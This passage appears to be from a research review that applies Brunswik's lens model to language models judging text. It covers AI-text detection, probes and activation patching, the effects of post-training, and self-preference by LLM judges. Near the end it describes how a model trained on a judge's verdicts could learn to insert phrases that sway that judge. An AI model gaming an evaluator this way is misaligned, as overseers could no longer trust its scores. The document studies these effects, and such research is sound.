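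No people took this test, so it can't show whether people have the same gap between recognising a cue and using it. The scenarios are also artificial, which makes it possible to separate the cues, but the test doesn't show how the models would treat them in ordinary documents.

### Brunswik's objection and a joint design

Brunswik distrusted experiments of this kind. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain two of his reasons in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. First, when an experimenter changes one variable, others can change with it. For example, if an experimenter shows objects of different sizes at a fixed distance, the larger objects also make larger images on the retina. Second, combining every level of one variable with every level of another separates the two, but it can produce items that do not exist outside the experiment.

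In audits of AI output, changing one cue can also change another, or can produce combinations that don't occur outside the experiment. Shortening an answer, for example, may also remove information, so a change in judgment may not be due to length alone. In the label experiments, some explanations from Reddit were dated 1950, before Reddit existed, and a judge may react to the mismatch between the label and the text as well as to the date. False source labels are less strange, but they change the label's validity, which is its correlation with the true source. If half of all answers come from AI and nine in ten labels are true, the validity is .8. In *Label Effects* it was zero, so relying on the label could not help a judge identify the source, as it would if most labels were true.

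There is less evidence that artificial items distort people's cue weights. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared judgments of realistic and unrealistic cases, and six reported differences. In the most striking result, which Hoffrage and Hertwig also cite in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, livestock experts judging pigs seemed to use nine to eleven cues when the cues varied independently on paper, but fewer than three when they judged photographs of real pigs. They judged only eight photographs, though, compared with 64 paper descriptions, and a regression on eight items can't detect many separate cues. In a study of car buyers, two cue weights differed between the designs, but both sets of weights predicted new choices equally well.

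Sampling real items, the core of representative design, avoids impossible combinations of cues but brings back the confounding that experiments remove. A joint design would use both sampling and experiments on the same material. Researchers would first draw a random sample of real items with their original labels, measure the cues, and have people and models judge the items. Regressions on this sample would give R_H, R_M and G_HM and, if there is a criterion, the cue validities. The validities have to come from this unedited sample because editing a text does not change who wrote it.

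The researchers would then take a random subset of items and make versions of each that differ in one cue, by no more than similar real items differ. Brunswik and a colleague did something similar in 1937, when they systematically combined the features of drawn faces but left out unrealistic combinations. For text, a practical precedent is *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training models that score answers. It rejects edits that lose too much of the original wording, applies stricter limits to mathematics and code, and shortens an answer only if it is substantially longer than its rival. An audit would also need unedited repeats to measure noise, and neutral rewrites to measure the effect of editing itself. Each person would see only one version of an item, and a model would judge each version in a separate conversation.

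Subtracting a cue's causal weight from its regression weight would then show, for each judge, how much of the regression weight came from other cues. If length had a regression weight of .3 for both a reader and a model, but shortening texts changed only the model's verdicts, the two would agree on ordinary texts for different reasons.

Such a study would have to be larger than the label experiments. If a swap changes 15% of verdicts, with a net shift of five percentage points, detecting that shift four times out of five takes about 460 pairs rather than 100. Collecting that many judgments is cheap with a model but expensive with people, so it would make sense to run the regressions first and save the human experiments for cues on which people and models seem to differ.

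## What a language model represents and what its verdict uses

A judge's verdicts often do not show whether the judge missed a cue or noticed it and misused it. The nurses, for example, matched the cues to the outcomes slightly less well with a mannequin than on paper, and their verdicts do not show why. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* notes that people in other studies had picked up cues unreliably from realistic simulations. But these nurses judged repeated cases as consistently with the mannequin as on paper. They may have misread the monitor, or read it correctly and weighted the vital signs differently.

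David Funder's model of personality judgment, on which Schlicker and colleagues based part of their trustworthiness model, separates these two failures. His textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton) gives the example of someone who saves a family from a burning building. To infer courage, an onlooker has to notice the rescue (*detection*) and interpret it correctly (*utilisation*). An onlooker who misses the rescue because their glasses broke fails at detection, and one who thinks the rescuer was showing off fails at utilisation.

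Laubrock applies this distinction to language models. Researchers can record and alter every internal state of a model while it judges a text, so they can test separately what the model represents and what its verdict uses.

### Two lenses in series

Laubrock divides the judge's side of the lens model into two lenses, one behind the other. *Encoding* turns the cues in a text into the language model's internal states. *Readout* turns those states into an answer to a question about the text, and an accurate answer requires both lenses.

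A language model splits a prompt into tokens and passes them through several dozen layers. Each layer computes a state, a long list of numbers, for every token. A token's state can depend on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model produces its answer from the state of the last token. If a question follows a text, information about the text can therefore reach the answer only through the tokens after the text.

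To test encoding, Laubrock fitted probes, here logistic regressions that predict authorship from a model's internal states, and applied them to texts left out of the fitting. To test readout, Laubrock asked each model in German whether a human or an AI had written the text, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

score = log p("AI") − log p("human")

The scores are more informative than the answers, which hardly varied. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. A general lean towards "human" lowers every score without changing their order, so it cannot by itself push the AUC below .50. Laubrock mostly reports d′, a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, which converts to an AUC as follows (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution):

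AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

The study compares six *base models*, which have only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions. The six models are two sizes of Gemma 3 from Google, Qwen3 from Alibaba, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Later stages reward it for better answers.

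### Student messages

The models encoded the difference between student and AI messages in the 300 chat messages. The median probe separated the two with an AUC of about .83, almost the same as the human readers' .82, but most of the models' own answers did worse than chance. In the table, the post-trained versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 are those after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | AUC, base | AUC, post-trained | G, post-trained |
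|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | .44 | .31 | −.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .40 | .28 | −.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | .32 | .29 | −.61 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | .44 | .30 | −.57 |
| OLMo 2 7B | .48 | .61 | .37 |

With an AUC of .28, Gemma 3 12B gave the student's message the higher AI score in 72% of mixed pairs.

For the lens model equation, Laubrock measured 34 cues in each message, covering length, vocabulary, readability, syntax and cohesion, as well as features that the students had named as typical of AI. The cross-validated R_e was .40. For four post-trained models, the cross-validated G was between −.49 and −.61, similar to the estimate for people judging StyleGAN2 faces. When G is negative, applying the same weights more consistently lowers accuracy, because it makes the first term of the equation more negative. The probes had a G of .69 to .78, which is expected because Laubrock fitted them to the true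 labels.

After post-training, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus all wrongly treated long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability in the students' writing as signs of an AI. Gemma 3 12B began doing this in post-training, when the correlation between its scores and the share of adjectives rose from −.06 to .27. Qwen3 already had a G of −.53 as a base model, while the other base models had values between −.28 and −.04. The features the students had named, such as dashes and perfect capitalisation, had little validity in the shortened messages, and the models hardly used them.

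Long words, nouns and low readability tend to occur together, so one cannot tell from the regression which of them affected the scores. Laubrock did not edit the messages to test this.

The human readers' cue weights are unknown, but they probably noticed something that was not among the 34 listed cues. With this mix of messages, their AUC of .82 corresponds to an achievement (r_a) of about .46 if the ratings follow bell curves. A judge who combined the 34 cues as well as possible and used nothing else would achieve about .40. The true limit may be somewhat higher, since 300 messages are few for estimating 34 weights, but readers using only those cues would still have had to combine them almost perfectly to do as well as they did.

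Labelled examples in the prompt helped the models, which suggests that their errors came partly from wrong assumptions about what AI messages look like. With 16 examples, the AUC on the chats rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions, while two examples alone hardly changed it. Post-trained models still did worse than their base models. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUC with 16 examples was .63 before post-training and .42 after.

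Across chats, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, post-training lowered the AUC in 14 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was for Gemma 3 4B on the newspaper segments, from .63 to .41. With two other wordings of the prompt included, the AUC fell in 39 of 54 comparisons, but it fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 cases. The average decline is therefore better established than the decline for any one model.

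The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and larger ones may not make the same mistake. In Laubrock's pilot, the bigger commercial models ranked the chats at or above chance, and Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of AI texts in the study by Desai and colleagues. Other researchers cannot check the results on the chats, because the students have not consented to publication. The newspaper and textbook corpora are also closed, so Laubrock repeated much of the analysis with public data.

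### Hotel reviews

One public dataset contains 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Guests wrote half of them, and paid writers who had never stayed at the hotels invented the rest. Probes separated genuine from fake reviews with AUCs of about .96 to .98, but the models' answers reached only .50 to .73.

Fifteen cues predicted the truth better than the 34 cues had in the chats (cross-validated R_e of .55, compared with .40). For the answers, G ranged from .15 to .83, so the models matched the cues poorly or moderately well but did not reverse them. Post-training lowered both G and accuracy in Gemma 3 4B (G from .83 to .26, AUC from .62 to .52) and raised both in Qwen3 (G from .17 to .53, AUC from .52 to .64). After post-training, the models ignored the most valid cue, first-person pronouns, which were more common in fake reviews (validity −.33).

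Gemma 3 4B's first G of .83 is higher than the average for people in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, yet its answers were not much better than guessing. The main reason is probably a bias toward positive reviews. All the base models rated positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones, and this accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance in their scores. Half of the reviews of each kind were fake, so this bias could not make their answers more accurate. G leaves the bias out because Laubrock measured the 15 cues relative to other reviews of the same tone, positive or negative, which removes the effect of tone from the weights. Post-training reduced tone's share of the variance to between 2% and 32%, except in OLMo 3, where it was still 76%.

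Post-training also made the models more alike. Among reviews of the same kind, the average correlation between five models' scores rose from .36 to .52, although only two of the five became clearly more accurate.

### Where post-training changes the answer

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's states, but not that the model uses it. To find out which states affect the answer, Laubrock used *activation patching*, which runs one version of a model but replaces some of its states at a chosen layer with those that another version computed for the same prompt. If the answers change to match the other version's, the replaced states account for the difference between the versions' answers.

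On the textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered Apertus's AUC from .62 to .49. Laubrock replaced some of the fine-tuned model's hidden states at layer 16 of 32 with those of the base model. Replacing the states for the summary gave an AUC of .47, while replacing the states for the question raised it to .61. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, therefore, the harm from fine-tuning lay in how the model drew on the text when processing the question.

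In the layers below layer 16, the question's states have already gathered information from the text, so readout is not a last step that the model adds to a finished representation. In Apertus, the text's states also carried part of the difference at lower layers, though in OLMo 2 they did not at any layer. When Laubrock joined the first 8 layers of the Apertus base model to the other 24 layers of the fine-tuned one, the AUC was .66, at least as good as the base model's. The relevant changes were therefore in the early layers' weights, although some of these joined models behaved unlike either of the models they were made from.

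In another test on public data, the models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the AUC of the models' answers was .71 for OLMo 2 and .27 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised both above .99. The base models may have ignored the "not" and answered according to whether the city and country belonged together. Probes fitted to statements without negation made this mistake, but Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers matched those probes' outputs on individual statements.

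Patching shows that fine-tuning repaired the two models differently. When the OLMo 2 base model received the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone, at layer 12, it gained 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encoded a negated statement. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23%, and most of the repair first appeared at the tokens after the statement. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that both models had learned the same thing. The OLMo 2 result also shows that encoding is a matter of degree. A probe could already extract the truth from the base model, but not in a form that the model's later layers used.

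### Training on news and judging chats

The fine-tuning data that Laubrock searched contained thousands of true-or-false judgments but no judgments of authorship. This could explain why fine-tuning improved true-or-false judgments and harmed authorship judgments, so Laubrock tested this explanation by changing the training data.

Each version of the experiment fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions added about 2,000 judgments of German news articles. Half of the articles came from an Austrian newspaper, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 generated the other half. The labels on these judgments were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that more formal articles are AI-generated. Another version asked an unrelated question about the same articles. The table gives the AUC of each version's answers.

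| Added judgments | New articles from the same sources | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .42 | .48 | .47 | .51 |
| Correct labels | >.99 | .94 | .84 | .34 |
| Random labels | .54 | .48 | .51 | .44 |
| Formality labels | .53 | .40 | .59 | .42 |
| Unrelated question | .51 | .45 | .49 | .51 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbook summaries, even though other AI models had written those texts. On the chats, the same training made the answers worse than chance. Probes could still identify authorship in the chats about as well as before (AUC of about .82), so the training had not erased that information.

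The cause was the same reversal of cues between genres that had caused errors in Gemma's newspaper probes. A probe that Laubrock fitted to the news articles in the OLMo 2 base model, before any fine-tuning, also ranked the chats backwards. The model's scores for individual chats correlated with this probe's scores at .68 after training with correct labels, but at only .04 after training with random labels. Classifiers based only on words or strings of letters in the news ranked the chats backwards too, but they predicted the trained model's scores less well (.32 and .43). The model had apparently learned to use what it already encoded about authorship in news, and it applied the same weights to chats.

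The effects of the formality labels mostly fit the validity of formality in each genre. AI texts were more formal than human ones in the textbook summaries, where these labels helped, and less formal in the newspaper segments, where they seemed to hurt, though not reliably. On the chats, the result depended on the comparison. The formal articles also differed from the others in length, topic and generator, so the model may have learned something besides formality.

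The experiment shows that a small set of labels can determine the direction in which a model uses a cue. It does not establish why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse. OLMo 2's official fine-tuning lowered the AUC on newspaper segments and textbook summaries to about .35, but it used 47 times as many conversations as the experiment's 20,000, which alone had no such effect. Researchers would have to remove or add particular kinds of conversation on a larger scale to find out which ones cause the decline.

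### Cues in the prompt

A judge can also respond to cues outside the text. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were by an AI. This is one of the few cues whose ideal weight is known, at least for a judge who takes the statement at face value. Moving from 20% to 80% should raise the score of every text by

log(.8/.2) − log(.2/.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the scores of five of the six models rose by 3.67 to 10.93, which was more than the ideal amount, though the size of the effect depended on the wording. Part of the increase reflects post-trained models' general tendency to give more extreme scores, since their scores for different texts were also further apart.

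In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced the use of a more misleading cue through post-training. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer by the model, or an irrelevant fact about that option. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong option.

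The researchers looked for the *attention heads* responsible, which are the components that carry information from one token to another. In three of the five models they tested, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint undid 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting random heads undid at most 8%. The heads originated before post-training. Base models followed hints too, and copying a base model's weights for these heads into its post-trained version hardly changed how often it switched.

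Post-training changed when the models used these heads and how strongly. In chat format, most base models could barely answer the questions, so there were few correct answers for hints to change. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints made it follow hints in chats as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 conversations. The last stage, reinforcement learning, increased the effect of the hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. For hints that suggested an answer, this moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

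Comparing base and post-trained models in chat format makes post-training look worse than it is. When the researchers gave both versions of each model plain text, post-training reduced switching in four of six models.

Reducing a model's attention to a cue does not make it a better judge. In Gemma 2 2B, cutting attention to the hint to a tenth removed 75% of the switching that wrong hints had caused, but it also removed 76% of the improvement from correct hints. The intervention lowers the cue's weight regardless of its validity. The evidence is mostly limited to multiple-choice questions. The same attention heads contributed only modestly to free-form answers, and several tests missed thresholds that the researchers had set in advance.

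### Separating a missed cue from an unused one

Laubrock's probes test whether a model encodes authorship, not whether it encodes word length or any other single cue. They can rule out the possibility that the models answered badly because nothing in their states distinguished the texts. That possibility was always unlikely, because the words themselves carry information about authorship that a model would almost certainly encode. A probe fitted to the average of the tokens' starting values, before the network had processed them, had an AUC of about .85 on the chats.

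Researchers can also fit probes to individual cues, as Kulumba, Vimont and Romary (2026) did in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* for models that identify the author of a text. The probes recovered word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words (such as "the" and "of") about equally well from every layer of every model, including one with no authorship training. Yet models that differed only in how they scored the similarity of texts could differ fourfold in performance, so a failure to encode these cues does not explain the gap.

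A probe for a cue still has to be combined with an intervention, because a model can encode a cue that has no influence on its answer. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found this in *Decoded but Unused* for moral framing, which is how a description presents an event as right or wrong. They could read the framing from a base model's states, but it had a causal effect on the model's moral judgment only after instruction tuning.

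With people, the nearest equivalent is to ask about the cue separately, as Miller and colleagues did when they had raters judge the proportions of faces. The ratings showed that people could see the difference, but other people judged which faces were real. Even when the same person answers both questions, asking about a cue may draw their attention to something they would otherwise have overlooked.

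Direct questions are also the main option for commercial models whose internal states outside researchers cannot examine. Zhang and colleagues used them to show that GPT-5.4 could identify the more reliable source every time, even though it gave that source's record little weight. A correct answer is good evidence that the model encodes the cue, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret. InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller open model, identified the better source only 49% of the time, and exchanging the two records changed its choices by just 5 points. The model may not have encoded which source was better, or it may have encoded this but failed to report it when asked. Because its weights are public, a probe could help determine which explanation is right.

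## When a model judges its own output

The lens model equation still holds when a model judges its own output, because it is a mathematical identity. But its terms can change meaning, because their usual interpretation depends on the text, the criterion and the judge having separate origins. Here the same network shapes both the text and the verdict, so unmeasured features can link the two. The labels that stand in for the truth may also come from a related model. The models that write the texts keep changing too, sometimes in response to the cues that judges use, so an estimate of a cue's validity may be out of date by the time researchers finish it.

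### Features that the text and the verdict share

Suppose a model writes with a certain rhythm that no researcher has measured, and favours text with that rhythm when it judges. This preference raises the model's C if the criterion is whether the model wrote the text, because the rhythm is then a valid cue. If the criterion is quality as rated by independent readers, and the rhythm is unrelated to quality, the preference does not raise C and makes the model less accurate.

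A high C usually suggests that a judge has noticed something other judges could learn to notice. A model, however, may respond to how probable a text is under its own weights. Readers cannot perceive this probability, and it differs between models, so unlike an ordinary cue, its validity depends on which model is judging.

Models may not use such cues to recognise their own writing. In a pilot for the study of chat messages, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether a human or an AI had written each message, and how confident they were. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI under any of the five prompt versions, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The confidence ratings were often more informative than the labels.

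| Model | Wrote some of the messages | AUC of confidence ratings, range over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | .20–.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | .53–.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | .63–.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | .69–.90 |

With its best prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the messages better than human readers did (.82), although it called nearly all of its own messages human. No model called more than 16% of the AI messages AI, so no model's achievement could have exceeded about .2 with this mix of messages. Having written the messages also gave no clear advantage, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote none of them and did about as well as the two models that had written them.

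Some models also rarely claim a text as their own when researchers ask them directly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed GPT-4 pairs of news summaries, with one in each pair written by GPT-4, and it picked out its own 73.5% of the time. When it saw one summary at a time, it almost never claimed authorship, whereas GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards claiming it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models to name the model that had written a text, and only four or five of those tested ever named themselves. Showing texts in pairs avoids the effect of a model's general tendency to claim or deny authorship.

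Models' internal states also contain more information about whether they wrote a text than their answers show, as Laubrock found for AI texts in general. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, asked three small models whether they had written a given text. The models were right 39% to 49% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then classified each text from the model's final internal state and edited that state to produce the matching answer, which raised accuracy to between 66% and 88%. Because the edit relies on a classifier fitted to labelled texts, the gain is evidence that the states contain this information, but it doesn't show that the models could have reported it unaided.

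Some apparent self-recognition relies on ordinary cues such as length. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could pick its own text out of a pair, partly by length. In three of four datasets, its texts were longer than the human ones. After the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its texts from human ones, but could hardly tell them from those of other chat models. In the fourth dataset, the human texts were longer, which had misled the model, so equalising the lengths made it more accurate. The base model also used length as a cue, but it tended to attribute longer texts to another author.

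The chat model's own texts were much more predictable to it than human texts, but its answers were barely correlated with predictability (.16 at most). In most comparisons, it would have done better by relying on predictability alone.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* tested whether models are better at detecting their own texts than those of other models, as they would be if writing a text generally helped a model to detect it. Each of 15 models wrote 1,000 texts and judged the texts of all 15, along with 1,000 human texts. Four models did significantly better on their own texts than on those of other models from the same generation, three did significantly worse, and eight showed no clear difference.

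Some of these differences exist because certain models' texts are easier or harder for all the models to judge. MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 8.0 F1 points higher on its own texts than on those of the other 2026 models, but the other 2026 models also scored 1.8 points higher on MiMo's texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.4 points lower on its own texts, and the others also scored 1.8 points lower on them. The study's comparison therefore overstates the size of both effects, but their direction is correct.

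Models from the same developer can interpret cues differently. DeepSeek-V3 took the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 text as signs of a human writer, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited the same text's predictable transitions and uniform tone as signs of a machine. These are only the reasons the models gave, but their verdicts also differed.

### Preferring its own answers, or better ones

A model can favour its own output without recognising it as its own if it weights cues the same way when it writes and when it judges. For example, a model that favours brevity in both roles will write short answers and rate short answers higher, whoever wrote them.

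Panickssery and colleagues go further and argue that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own text, and self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. But models they trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, fell on the same line. This would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model uses much the same cues to answer "which did you write?" and "which is better?", so any training that changes one answer also changes the other.

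The obvious reply to all such findings is that a model may prefer its own output because it is better. A strong model that compares its answers with a weak model's ought to choose its own most of the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allow for this by separating deserved votes from undeserved ones. In simpler notation, their measure is

bias = (1 − A) U − A (1 − D)

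Here A is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better. D is the judge's average probability of voting for its own answer on those questions, and U is the same probability when its own answer is worse. If A is .8, D is .95 and U is .4, the judge votes for its own answer 84% of the time. The bias is only .04, even though the judge picks its own answer in 40% of the cases where that answer is worse.

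Even U can be misleading, because a judge that got a question wrong may not be able to tell which answer is right. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

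The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more than in the control. The excess for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.3 points. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for those of other models. However, GPT-5, a related model, decided which summaries were inferior. The control may also remove some real bias. If some of the replacement answers come from the judge's own model family, they share features with the judge's answers, and a preference for those features cancels out.

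A preference for machine text is hard to interpret without a measure of quality. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare human summaries with generated ones of about the same length. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and most preferred the generated one more strongly when the two shared fewer words and phrases. Fang and colleagues treat this as a bias, but a justified preference would produce the same pattern, because a judge has little to choose between when two summaries are nearly identical. The judges also favoured summaries by a model with only one billion parameters, so this is at most a preference for machine prose in general.

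*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference on selections of story ingredients instead of prose. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 one-sentence ingredients, 30 times over, and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 with the sources hidden. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, the paper reports an average self-preference of .18 points. The average fell to .003 when two judges that had put almost all their ratings on two adjacent scores were excluded.

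The models scored the same selections about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model", and the actual source made no difference. The blind result does not rule out that these models prefer their own prose, because the design removed the wording that such a preference might depend on.

### Comparing judges on the same answers

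Chae and colleagues had to adjust for both the quality of the output and the severity of the judge because either can look like self-preference. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own summaries with the scores other evaluators gave them. On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own summaries and Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own. But a judge that gives low scores to all summaries would also seem to underrate its own.

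Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoid the problem of severity by making judges choose between two answers. In their *crossed design*, judges from four model families compared every pairing of answers from the same four families, in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures preference for the family. The share of support that judges from family j give to answers from family c is

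P(j, c) = .5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is how well family c does with all judges, and γ_jc is the extra support it gets from family j in particular. The γ for a family judged by itself is the quantity of interest.

Comparing the support that one family's answers get from their own judge with the support they get from the other three judges gives 4/3 γ, because the quality of the answers is the same on both sides. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three families gives 4/3 (b + γ), where b is the value of b_c for the judge's own family. The b appears because the four values of b_c add up to zero, so the other three average −b/3. With this second comparison, a family that writes good answers looks biased.

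| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Bias, comparing answers | Bias, comparing judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | .620 | .544 | .160 | .076 |
| Llama 3.1 | .542 | .509 | .056 | .034 |
| Gemma 2 | .543 | .459 | .057 | .084 |
| Yi 1.5 | .497 | .421 | −.004 | .076 |

Yi seems impartial in the first comparison only because its answers were the weakest. In the second, all four families favour their own answers, by 6.7 percentage points on average. That is larger than most gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks models by a judge's verdicts. The true preference may be even larger, because Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places. This happened on 55.4% of the pairs.

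Controlling for two human raters' verdicts did not reduce the preference. The raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they saw, so they may have missed some differences in quality. Still, the result makes it unlikely that better answers explain the whole effect.

Awuni and colleagues also measured the cue that readers cannot perceive, which is how predictable a text is to the judge. The average token in an answer from the judge's own family had a probability of about .50 under the judge's weights, compared with .25 for other families. When they added this predictability to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. Predictability statistically accounts for much of the judge's preference for its own family, though it may be a proxy for other features shared by a family's texts. The model families date from 2024, and newer judges may differ.

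### Labels from a related model

If a related model supplies the criterion, a shared quirk can pass for accuracy. Suppose that a model's quality labels correlate at .8 with true quality and at .6 with a quirk of its family, such as a liking for a certain kind of opening sentence. Quality and the quirk are unrelated. A machine judge from the same family correlates at .4 with quality and at .5 with the quirk. A human judge correlates at .5 with quality and at 0 with the quirk. Their measured achievement is

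machine: .8 × .4 + .6 × .5 = .62

person: .8 × .5 + .6 × 0 = .40

The person is the better judge of quality, but the machine appears far better. The order would reverse even with better labels, as long as they correlated with the quirk at just over .2, meaning that the quirk accounted for about 4% of their variance.

The decomposition does not expose the mistake. The table shows the results with and without an added cue that captures the quirk, assuming that the researchers' cues capture quality completely.

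| Judge and cues | R_e | R_M or R_H | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, quality cues only | .80 | .40 | 1 | .55 |
| Machine, quality and quirk | 1 | .64 | .97 | undefined |
| Person, quality cues only | .80 | .50 | 1 | 0 |
| Person, quality and quirk | 1 | .50 | .80 | undefined |

When the analysis includes only quality cues, the machine's C of .55 looks like skilled use of cues that the researchers missed. The usual check is to add the missing cue, but here that makes the results more misleading. The quirk then counts as a valid cue, so the machine appears to weight the cues almost ideally and the person appears to neglect one of them.

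Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is incorrect, because good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

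The researchers then graded models against the answers of one model, the judge, instead of the official answers. This inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and lowered that of stronger ones. Scores can be inflated because a wrong answer counts as correct when the judge gave the same one. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of questions and a model on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge marks .55 + .15 × .6 = 64% of the model's answers correct. If they did so on only a third of those questions, the figure would be 60%, the model's true accuracy.

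Attempts to measure self-preference can have the same problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) separates preference from quality by comparing answers of equal quality, but other model judges decide which answers are equal. If those judges share a quirk with the model under test, answers they rate as equal may differ in quality. The judges' scores cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation.

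### Validities that change with the writers

Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors missed most texts by some new models, and detectors in other studies also did worse on new models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, detectors from 2026 missed 6% to 7% of texts by older models but 13% of texts by 2026 models. *SnapJudge* (2026), which describes detectors for mathematical and scientific writing, reports a sharper drop. At a threshold that flags one human passage in 20,000, its detectors caught only 40% of proofs typeset in LaTeX by GPT-6 Astra, a model whose writing was not in their training data. Adding 1,150 passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data, raised the figure to 79%, so the proofs must still have contained valid cues. In the lens model's terms, R_e probably remained high while the old detectors' G fell.

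Neither study shows that anyone designed the new models to avoid detection, since new models may simply write differently. The chat messages provide a more direct test, because the two models revised them to remove what students said still sounded like AI. Laubrock found that this revision changed the AUC of the open models' answers by no more than .04. The open models had hardly used the cues that the students named, so removing those cues made little difference.

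Adaptation is a greater concern when the judge's verdicts help to train the writer, and developers use model judges to select training data. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which inserting a short phrase such as "solution:" swayed judges. A model rewarded in training for favorable verdicts from such a judge could learn to insert the phrase, which would become common in both good and bad answers. Brunswik's approach assumes that cue validities describe an environment independent of the judge. That assumption would no longer hold, because the weight the judge gives to each cue would have helped to determine the cue's validity. None of these studies follows this process from one model to the next.

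### Repairs

The most important fix is to use a criterion that does not depend on a related model. Researchers can run code to see whether it works, keep records of who wrote each text, or ask people to rate texts without knowing the source. Human ratings are noisy, but noise distorts the comparison less than a bias shared by the judge and the criterion. If the labels in the worked example had correlated at .8 with quality and the rest had been noise, measured achievement would have been .32 for the machine and .40 for the person. Both figures are too low, but the order is right. When human labels are too expensive for the whole audit, researchers can label a random subset to estimate how far each judge's scores are off for each writer. Kim and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration for every pair of judge and model.

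Without independent labels, researchers can look for contradictions, such as a model that accepts both a statement and its negation. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models can share an internally consistent error, which this check would miss.

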